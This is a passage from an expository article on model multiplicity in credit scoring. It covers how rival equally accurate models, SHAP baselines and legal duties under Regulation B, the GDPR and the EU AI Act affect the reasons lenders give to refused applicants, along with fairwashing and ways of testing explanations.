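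Suppose the lender in the three-model example deployed model B. The stated debt ranks second in the averages, with 3 points, but last in model B, with 1. An applicant who relies on the averages to dispute the stated debt is disputing the feature that mattered least in the decision. This is the main objection to explaining one model's decision with an average over several. Caraker and colleagues largely accept its premise, since they propose to explain a consensus of models instead of a single one.

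The range of 1 to 5 contains the right value but doesn't identify it. Every statement in the partial order is true of model B, because B was one of the models that had to agree. However, the order omits that the stated debt came last.

One reply is that the lender can deploy the ensemble, which makes the averaged SHAP values exact. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between model scores, so the Shapley values of an averaged score are the averages of the members' Shapley values, provided the baseline is the same. If the lender refuses the applicant based on the average score of models A, B and C, then 5, 3, 1.7 and 0.3 are the correct attributions for the model that made the decision.

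This works only if the lender averages the scores. With a cut-off of 1 and scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 3, a majority vote accepts the applicant while the average, 1.6, leads to a refusal, so an explanation of the average wouldn't explain the vote. DASH's ties also become harder to justify once the lender deploys the average, because the test ties the two debt records while the deployed ensemble gives the stated debt almost twice the weight of the other.

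Caraker and colleagues cite a 2025 recommendation by Paillard and colleagues to compute SHAP values from one large ensemble, and report that this was no more stable than explaining the best single model (0.956 against 0.958). But the ensemble they tested was 2,000 boosted trees trained in sequence, so the result isn't evidence against deploying an average of separately trained models.

Random forests, which do average separately trained trees, give the reply some support. A random forest is a single model that a lender can deploy, and on the breast cancer data its rankings were almost as stable as DASH's (0.922 against 0.925). On the California housing data, random forests had the most stable rankings, at 0.998, but their typical prediction error was 0.517, compared with 0.452 for DASH.

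The lender would also have to run all 25 models for each applicant, and nobody can read that many boosted-tree models. The ensemble's reasons would still depend somewhat on the arbitrary choice of seeds, although each attribution would vary only about a fifth as much between ensembles as between single models.

### Reconciling the models

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, edit the models' predictions until they agree, and then train one simple model to imitate the result. They offer three techniques, which a lender can combine:

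- **Outlier correction** looks for past cases whose outcome contradicts a confident average prediction. It reverses the recorded outcome in the training data, or replaces it with the average prediction in the validation data (cases held back for checking).
- **Local patching** examines validation cases similar to the new one. If a model's errors there are mostly in one direction, it shifts the prediction to compensate, unless this would increase the error on those cases.
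- **Pairwise reconciliation** takes the two models that disagree most and finds the validation cases where one predicts a much higher risk than the other. It moves the less accurate model towards the recorded outcomes and the average of all the models, then applies the correction to new cases with the same disagreement.

Pairwise reconciliation often brought the measures of disagreement close to zero, and the combined techniques kept accuracy competitive. Outlier correction alone didn't consistently reduce disagreement. It is also the hardest technique to defend to an applicant, because it would treat someone who repaid a loan despite a high predicted risk as an outlier and record them as a defaulter.

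Haghighat and colleagues reconcile only predictions, so their procedure would change nothing for the applicant at (2, 2), who already gets the same score from all three models. When the procedure does correct a prediction, the original attributions no longer match it. If it lowers a predicted risk from 70% to 55%, the model's SHAP values still add up to the difference between 70% and the baseline. They leave out the 15-point correction, which is based on other people's outcomes.

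Training a simple model on the reconciled predictions solves that problem, because the lender can explain the simple model directly. The simple model can be nearly as accurate as more complex ones. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven leaves that was about 72% accurate, similar to the boosted trees and neural networks. But many simple models may match the reconciled predictions equally well. If those predictions depend on debt, one tree could use the applicant's stated debt and another the credit bureau's figure, and the lender's choice of tree would determine which record an applicant needs to correct.

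## The reasons a lender must give by law

A lender may be able to compute dozens of explanations for one refusal, but its letter to the applicant has to give particular reasons. Refused applicants have a legal right to reasons in both the United States and the European Union. In both, the lender has to explain the system it actually used, but it has much more freedom in how it explains it.

### Principal reasons under Regulation B

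The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the American law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the rules for applying it. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. The statement of reasons must "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", in the wording that BankersOnline reproduces. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

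The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit scoring system may cite only factors in that system, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose such a factor, for example the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

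These rules address model-induced multiplicity fairly directly. If the lender with two identical debt records deployed the model $x_1$, it must name the stated debt, even though an equally accurate model would have used the credit bureau's figure. An average over many retrained models could give weight to a factor that the deployed model never scored, and so could the conditional Shapley value. On a plain reading of the rules, a lender couldn't give such a factor as a reason.

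The rules on wording are looser. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If one explanation is that an applicant has too many credit accounts and another is that they have too few, the lender could send the same letter for either, citing "number of accounts". The applicant wouldn't see the conflict or know whether to open an account or close one.

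Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in refusing an applicant must also disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB warns that this disclosure doesn't replace the list of reasons for the refusal. The two lists can differ without either being wrong, because one explains the credit score and the other explains the lending decision.

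Lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement must take their reasons for refusal from the stage the applicant failed. If an application passes scoring but a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the application after further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages.

### A scorecard with two main reasons

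The CFPB's commentary does not require any single method for selecting reasons, so different methods can produce different reasons for the same decision. It describes two that a lender may use with a credit scoring system. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for only those whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

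An invented scorecard shows how the two methods can conflict. It awards points for three factors, and the lender refuses anyone with a total below 95. An applicant with 20, 30 and 25 points has a total of 75, so the lender refuses them.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just above the cutoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
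| B | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 105 | 30 | 97 | 22 |

Factor A is the main reason under the first method and factor B under the second, and a lender may use either. Because the total is a simple sum, the shortfalls are exact Shapley values with the sign reversed, so the two methods are SHAP with different baselines.

In this example, people who barely pass also tend to have few points on factor A but make up for it on factor B. The second method explains why the applicant did worse than people who just got a loan. Its shortfalls add up to 22, close to the 20 points that the applicant lacked. The first method explains why the applicant did worse than the average applicant, so its result depends on who else applies. If the lender began to attract different customers and the average for factor A fell from 35 to 28, the applicant's shortfall on A would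 be 8, and B would become the main reason by this method too, even though the scorecard and the applicant's points had not changed.

The lender may also choose whether to calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. The commentary doesn't define "slightly above". A lender may instead use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. Suppose the most points available for the three factors are 40, 50 and 60, and the lender measures how far the applicant fell below each maximum. The shortfalls are 20, 20 and 35, so C is the main reason. That looks like a different result, but the commentary contains no measure of similarity, and the two approved methods already give different results.

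The applicant may not see this conflict. Regulation B doesn't set the number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. With only three factors, the lender could list them all. But on a scorecard with a dozen factors, the two methods could produce quite different lists of four. A cautious lender could run both methods and include the leading factors from each.

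### Models that don't award points

Both approved methods require a separate score for each factor, which neural networks and boosted trees do not have. The closest equivalent is probably SHAP, with either all applicants or those just above the cutoff as the background data. On a simple scorecard, this gives exactly the same shortfalls as the approved methods. But the commentary on selecting reasons does not cover SHAP or how to divide the effect of two factors that matter only in combination.

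The commentary also doesn't cover run-induced multiplicity. Once a lender has fixed its averages, the approved methods give the same answer every time. SHAP may give different answers if it uses a random sample of background rows, and two of the runs for Alice's refusal gave top-3 lists with no features in common. A lender that sent her one of those lists would struggle to show that it had included every principal reason. The lender could use more background rows, or list the factors that ranked highly in any of several runs, but the commentary requires neither.

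Sampling is also a problem for a lender that asks a language model for the reasons behind a decision. If the decision depended only on short employment, a letter that cites the applicant's debts doesn't describe the factor actually considered, even if six of ten sampled rationales cite those debts.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once had guidance, Circular 2022-03, on refusals based on complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse a failure to give reasons by claiming that its technology was too complicated or opaque. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms for refusal notices.

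The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, with no replacement for either. They were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew together in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). A summary in the National Consumer Law Center's library notes that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of them. Its reason was a general policy against issuing guidance. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the CFPB as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but deciding that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

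The withdrawal left Regulation B and its commentary in place. The current *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* includes amendments effective from 21 July 2026. A lender must still disclose its actual reasons, even if its model is hard to understand. But lenders no longer have an official statement applying this duty to complex algorithms, and applicants may have less assurance that the regulator will enforce it in those cases.

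### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this information insufficient, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act, and CK went back to court.

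The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough by itself. It must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The duty exists so that people can express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

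The words "actually applied" point to the deployed system, as under Regulation B. A company can't satisfy the duty by explaining a different model that gives the same result. But the judgment doesn't address the choice between attribution methods or baselines, or explanations that change from one run to the next.

The CJEU did suggest that, in a case like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The invented scorecard shows that one refusal can have several such explanations. The applicant needed 20 more points and could have reached the threshold with 40 points on factor A, 50 on B, 45 on C, or 10 more on each of A and B. Any one of these changes would have been enough. The CJEU did not say which counterfactual a company should choose, or how many it should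 give.

The applicant would not have learned any of this from the American reasons for the same refusal. Raising factor A to the average for all applicants brings the total to 90, and raising factor B to the average for applicants just above the cutoff brings it to 87. The lender would refuse the loan either way. Counterfactual explanations are also easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed data and see whether the decision changes.

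CK might not have that access. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it treated the right to check one's personal data as separate from the right to an explanation. So an applicant may be able to confirm that the inputs were correct but not tell whether the company picked the most convenient of several explanations. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access in trade secret cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

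The judgment comes closest to addressing multiplicity when it discusses the conflict between CK's good score and her refusal. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference if the Austrian court confirmed it. However, the conflict was between two results rather than two explanations of one result. A lawyer could argue that a company with two conflicting explanations must also explain to the applicant why they differ, but the CJEU didn't consider that situation.

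The ruling covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in the earlier SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

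### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. A person has this right when the deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

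This right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a risk score, the lender has to explain what part the score played. But the term "main elements" is no more precise than "principal reasons". The Article doesn't say how to identify these elements, and it doesn't mention other models or conflicting explanations.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application, because none of the exceptions to that date covers it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the systems affected. Under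 the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027.

A refused applicant may not yet be able to use Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. A lender could argue that its credit model won't legally be a high-risk system until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result.

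### A proposal to report conflicting predictions

The AI Act's rules on accuracy might do more to expose multiplicity than its right to an explanation. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider, which develops a system, should measure how much equally accurate models disagree about each person. The deployer would receive a tool to check this disagreement before relying on a prediction.

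Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude from several provisions of the Act that accuracy over a whole dataset is not enough. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider's technical documentation must include "degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Article 13 requires similar information for deployers "when appropriate". But the full wording in both Annex IV and Article 13 is "specific persons or groups of persons", and the paper's quotations leave out the last four words. A provider could therefore argue that separate accuracy figures for groups, such as younger and older applicants, are sufficient.

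The proposed measure is the *conflict ratio*. If $n_1(x)$ models in the Rashomon set would refuse applicant $x$ and $n_0(x)$ would accept, it is

$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_0(x),\, n_1(x)\}}{n_0(x) + n_1(x)}.$$

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models give the same decision, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. When δ is 0, it is the same as ordinary ambiguity. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers involve a human in cases with a high conflict ratio, or reconsider using the system.

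Training a limited number of models with different settings, seeds and samples of the training data reduces the computation needed to find conflicting predictions. On artificial data where the amount of conflict was known, 10,000 decision trees trained on the same records missed much of it, but 200 trees trained on different random samples of those records found nearly all of it. On COMPAS, 500 trees gave an ambiguity of 43.5%, compared with 52.0% for the full set of more than two million good trees. A provider that relied on the 500 trees would miss about one in six of the people with conflicting predictions.

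The results also depend on which models count as comparable. In the main experiment, on employment data, the best tree was 77.6% accurate, and the researchers accepted trees up to ten percentage points less accurate. Few lenders would regard a model with 68% accuracy as an alternative to one with 78%. For boosted trees and neural networks, the tolerance was a more realistic two points.

Even with a strict tolerance, models can agree on a wrong prediction. The Catalan prison formulas mostly misclassified the same people, so many of those people would have had a low conflict ratio despite the wrong prediction.

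The proposal covers only predictions. For the applicant with two identical debts of 2, all three of the lender's models refuse the loan, so the conflict ratio is 0 even though the reasons conflict. For the applicant at (2, 0), one model refuses and two accept, so the ratio is one third. A provider that has already stored the alternative models could also count how often the main reason changes among those that refuse. But the provisions that Frohnapfel and colleagues rely on are about performance, and it would be a stretch to read them as requiring this count.

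The Digital Omnibus also postponed these provisions to December 2027 for credit systems. Once they apply, the provider will have to give the information to authorities and deployers, so a lender could know that its models disagreed about an applicant without having to say so in the refusal letter.

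## Whether an explanation of the deployed model states the real reason

Even if a lender follows the American and European rules and explains its deployed model correctly, an applicant may still wonder whether the refusal letter gives the real reason. "Real reason" can mean at least three things, and an explanation can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

### Three claims about one refusal

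Take the applicant whose two debt records both show 2, and suppose the lender deployed the model $x_1$, which refuses scores above 1. The letter gives the stated debt as the reason. Someone who calls this the real reason could be making any of these claims:

- *Dependence*: the deployed model's output depended on the stated debt.
- *Uniqueness*: this is the only correct summary of how the model reached its output.
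- *Necessity*: the data required a model that relies on the stated debt.

Dependence is true here, because if the lender lowers the stated debt to 1 and reruns the model, the score falls to 1 and the applicant gets the loan. Uniqueness is false, because the contribution of the stated debt depends on the comparison. It adds 2 points compared with someone who has no debt, but takes off 1 point compared with someone who has debts of 3. Necessity is also false, because the model $x_2$ fits the past records equally well.

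These answers can change independently. Suppose new borrowers arrive whose two records differ, and only the stated debt predicts who defaults. Necessity then becomes true, although the deployed model and the rival summaries of it stay the same. Uniqueness can change if the applicant asks a narrower question, such as which single record would have to change, and to what value. The only answer is a stated debt of 1 or less, so uniqueness holds for that question whether or not the data required the model. With both changes, all three claims are true.

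Even if every accurate model uses a feature, a particular decision may not depend on it. For example, every accurate model might refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy or very high debts. These models would still refuse an applicant with both if the bankruptcy were removed from the file.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. They used four methods to explain a boosted-tree income model's prediction for one person. One version of SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest to the ninth. This disagreement is good evidence that the prediction has no single correct explanation, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about how the model's output depends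 on its inputs. Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner query the model directly, which would be pointless without such facts.

### Only the deployed model made the decision

The simplest position, and the main reply to the theorem about unstable rankings, is that the rival models are irrelevant because none of them made the decision. If a judge convicts someone because of a fingerprint, the reason for the conviction stays the same even if another judge would have relied on a witness. Likewise, an applicant who disputes the credit bureau's figure because $x_2$ would have used it is wasting effort.

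This position is right that the decision depended on the deployed model, but it doesn't show that the decision has only one explanation, because the lender still has to choose an explanation method and a baseline for that model.

It also does little to help an applicant who asks why the model uses the stated debt in the first place. In the earlier training example, the random starting weights determined which of the two records the model mostly relied on. A full history of the refusal would therefore include a random number, which explains how the model came to rely on that record but not why it should.

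### An explanation that doesn't justify the model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish explaining a decision from justifying how a lender makes decisions. They describe two credit models from earlier research that make the same prediction for every person in the data. One relies on gender, and the other on income and tax payments. Each model's explanation could be accurate, but few people would find the two equally acceptable.

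Developers used to justify a model by its accuracy, assuming that only one model could be the most accurate. If many models are equally accurate, accuracy does not justify choosing one over the others. An applicant could accept that the lender's explanation is correct and still ask why the lender chose a model that makes a later approval harder to get. According to Black, Raghavan and Barocas, American credit law requires lenders to explain each refusal, but they have to justify their method only when they face a claim that it disadvantages a protected group.

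One reply, drawn from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, is that nobody is entitled to one model over an equally accurate alternative. That is plausible, but equal accuracy doesn't oblige anyone to accept the unfavourable model either. Creel and Hellman reply that arbitrariness matters only if every lender uses the same algorithm, so that a refused applicant has nowhere else to go. Black, Raghavan and Barocas answer that the credit laws seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant has alternatives.

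They also cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. They assume that the bureaus hold similar information and predict about equally well. Much of the difference could come from disagreement between equally accurate models only if that assumption is true.

Their remedy is a "meta-rule", a written list of requirements beyond accuracy, with a justification for each. For example, a lender might require that its model use only information from the applicant's recent banking activity. For the lender with two debt records, a suitable requirement would be to prefer information that applicants can easily correct. If correcting the application form takes a day and correcting a credit bureau's file takes months, this favours the model that uses $x_1$. The data still don't require that model,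 so the claim of necessity remains false, but the lender now has a reason for choosing it.

Several models may satisfy the same meta-rule. Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest taking a majority vote among them, drawing one at random for each prediction, or drawing one at random and using it for everyone. They distinguish a random choice, which someone makes deliberately, from an arbitrary one, which nobody thinks about. A random draw may be a fair way to choose between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it doesn't make the stated debt a better reason for refusing a loan.

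They also claim that, for any person, there is in theory an equally accurate model that would reverse that person's prediction, although developers may not be able to find it. In the Catalan prison study, however, most people got the same prediction from every formula. The demand to justify the decision is therefore most pressing for people near the threshold, but the demand to justify the reasons can apply to anyone.

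### Explanations that survive a change of model

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, observes that some people want to know how a model turns inputs into outputs, while others want to use the model to learn about real patterns in the world, such as whether people with short employment default more often. For the second purpose, Hancox-Li argues, an explanation should be robust, meaning that several partly independent methods lead to it.

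The argument comes from the philosophy of science. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8%. A feature that matters in only one of several accurate models lacks this support. Hancox-Li cites a study of the COMPAS data in which accurate models that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. Explaining one model that barely uses race would not show that race is unimportant in the data.

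But equally accurate models don't provide independent evidence if they learned from the same records, and Hancox-Li leaves open how far they count as independent. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a medical model might identify age as the cause of a disease when the real cause is smoking, which the data don't include. Every accurate model trained on those data could do the same, so their agreement wouldn't show that age was the cause.

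Hancox-Li also considers the objection that an applicant doesn't need to know about models the lender never used. The deployed model's explanation may be enough for experienced data scientists, who know that developers discard many good models. But a layperson is likely to take the explanation as a justification and assume that it rests on a real pattern. Hancox-Li calls it "a form of miseducation" to give that person one explanation when a hundred others would have served equally well.

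The robust explanation, "debt", is better advice for an applicant who can change their finances, while the model's own explanation, "stated debt", is better for one who needs to correct a record. "Debt" is robust because all three models use at least one of the two records. An applicant who repays half the debt lowers both records to 1 and gets the loan under any of the models. But if the stated debt is a typing error and the applicant corrects it to 1, the score falls to 1 under $x_1$, falls to 1.5 under the average, and doesn't change under $x_2$. Only the score under $x_1$ is then low enough for a loan.

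### A model simple enough to read

Rudin and colleagues would avoid much of the problem by deploying a model simple enough to need no separate explainer. A person can read a small decision tree or scorecard directly, so its explanation is "faithful and complete by design". They argue that an explanation of a complex model, by contrast, may list the wrong factors, or list the right ones without describing how the model used them. They want simple models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions, such as when nobody can build an accurate one.

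Seeing the whole model can tell an applicant more than a feature attribution would. Suppose the model is the rule "refuse if debts exceed 10,000 and employment is under a year". A refused applicant who sees this rule knows that fixing either condition would reverse the decision. A feature attribution would divide the score between the two features and lose that information. Using the rule itself as the explanation also avoids sampling error, since nobody has to estimate anything.

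But the lender still has to choose which simple model to use. On the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues built an additive model that scores each of 11 features separately. It was 72.3% accurate, about the same as their seven-leaf tree, which uses features only in combination. The two models could give an applicant different reasons, each complete and correct for its own model. Necessity is therefore no more secure with simple models than with complex ones.

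An explanation of the deployed model also depends on the choice of baseline. The earlier scorecard simply adds points, yet the two methods in the official American commentary gave different main reasons for the same refusal, one factor A and the other factor B. The lender could avoid that conflict by sending the entire scorecard, but Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that companies often refuse to disclose models that might help competitors. If the letter lists only four of 11 features, the lender still needs a rule for selecting them.

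Rudin and colleagues see the large number of good models as an advantage, because an expert can choose one that fits what is known about the subject. Hancox-Li worries that, since experts can rarely narrow the options to one model, a company may pick the one whose explanation looks best to the public.

### Choosing the explanation that suits the lender

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this freedom. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model while appearing fairer. It minimises

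$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K,$$

where error is the share of people on whom the list and the original model disagree, unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and $K$ is the number of rules. Raising $\beta$ makes the list look fairer but less like the original.

They tested the method on random forests, imagining a group of people who demanded explanations of their predictions. For a model that predicts income, the best list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people and reduced the apparent gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. For a recidivism model, the best list reduced the apparent gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreed with the forest on only 74.8% of people. An auditor who could compare that list with the forest would probably notice that they disagreed on about one person in four.

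The results for individual complaints look more alarming, but they come from a much weaker test. With $\beta = 0.9$, Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women with unfavourable income predictions and found a list for each that gave her the same prediction as the forest and showed no unfairness among similar people. Each list had to match the forest on only one person, so a list that gave everyone an unfavourable prediction would also pass, since it treats both groups alike.

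These lists imitate the deployed model, so a lender that presented one as its actual decision rule would be making a false claim about what its decisions depend on. Bordt and colleagues describe a subtler problem, where each explanation is computed correctly but the company picks a convenient one. The company can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the reference data. In one of their artificial examples, comparing a person with their own demographic group instead of the whole population moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

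*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant, "If your income had been twice as high, you would have received the loan", and leave out that belonging to another group would also have been enough.

Selective explanations of this kind can also persuade people. Hancox-Li describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with a model for bail decisions. Participants found explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable than ones that mentioned them, although all the explanations described the same model and matched its predictions about equally well.

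A company could go further and choose its model for the sake of the explanation. Of the two credit models that make identical predictions, it could deploy the one that uses income and tax payments instead of gender. Its letters would then be accurate, but comparing approval rates for men and women would reveal the same gap under both models. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly.

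That is good advice for detecting discrimination. It is less helpful to an applicant, who needs to know what to correct and usually can't query the model. To help applicants, a supervisor could require the lender to commit to an explanation method and baseline before any applications arrive, so that it can't choose them case by case. Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism doesn't apply to simple models, but they know of no research that tests such models when the company and the applicant have opposing interests.

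### Testing explanations across a Rashomon set

An examiner with access to the model can check whether an attribution matches the model's behaviour. In June 2026, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* proposed doing this for many good models at once. The examiner doesn't need to know the true explanation. They predict how each model should respond to a changed input if its explanation is right, make the change, and record how often the response differs from the prediction.

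The experiment trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. That left 16 models for houses and the 27 wine models described earlier. Four of the five tests produced these failure rates:

| Expected behaviour | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature matters more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
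| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The second row is the most relevant to model-induced multiplicity. A model passes only if two comparisons come out as expected, so if each comparison were a coin toss, about 75% of cases would fail. The observed failure rates are close to that. The paper therefore suggests that when explanations differ between good models, the difference often comes from the explainer rather than from how the models work.

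That inference is uncertain because the tests measure the response to one fixed change in a feature, while SHAP measures the difference from a baseline. For the defendant with three prior offences, SHAP ranks the offences first, but a small change in their number leaves the score the same. SHAP would therefore fail the test in the first row even though its attribution is correct for the quantity it measures. LIME's slightly better results may be partly due to its use of nearby records, which makes it more like the test.

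The experiment is also small, with 50 test cases per dataset, and a tolerance of 15% is generous.

### How human reasons compare

People who make decisions don't always know their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory rather than by observing their own thinking. A language model's rationale can leave out an influence in much the same way.

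Critics thought this conclusion went too far. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers could see the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, while each shopper knew only about their own choice. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, even if their explanations afterwards are less reliable. The reasons a loan officer notes while reviewing a file may therefore be more trustworthy than those the officer reconstructs a month later.

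Comparing the model to a loan officer gives some support to the view that only the actual decider matters, because an applicant doesn't usually expect one officer's reasons to match those of every other competent officer. But the comparison doesn't excuse a lender from testing its model. The lender can resubmit the same application with one fact changed, a test that works less well on an officer, who would remember the original file.

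A human officer can also answer follow-up questions. Bordt and colleagues point out that people learn to trust someone whose explanations repeatedly turn out to be right, and that this person has a reason to stay honest. But a refused applicant often gets a single letter and has no further dealings with the lender.

Meyer, Kim and Albarghouthi (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed laypeople about the existence of several equally good models. Respondents thought it made a model's outcomes less fair, but they did not think it made the model inappropriate to use. They strongly opposed dealing with it by using a single model as if there were no others, or by randomising the outcomes.

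The survey answers suggest that many people would not be satisfied to hear that only the deployed model matters. They also count against drawing a model at random for each prediction, an option that Black, Raghavan and Barocas propose. But the survey concerned arbitrary predictions. If every good model would refuse an applicant, each for a different reason, the applicant might care less about how the lender chose its model and more about which record to correct.
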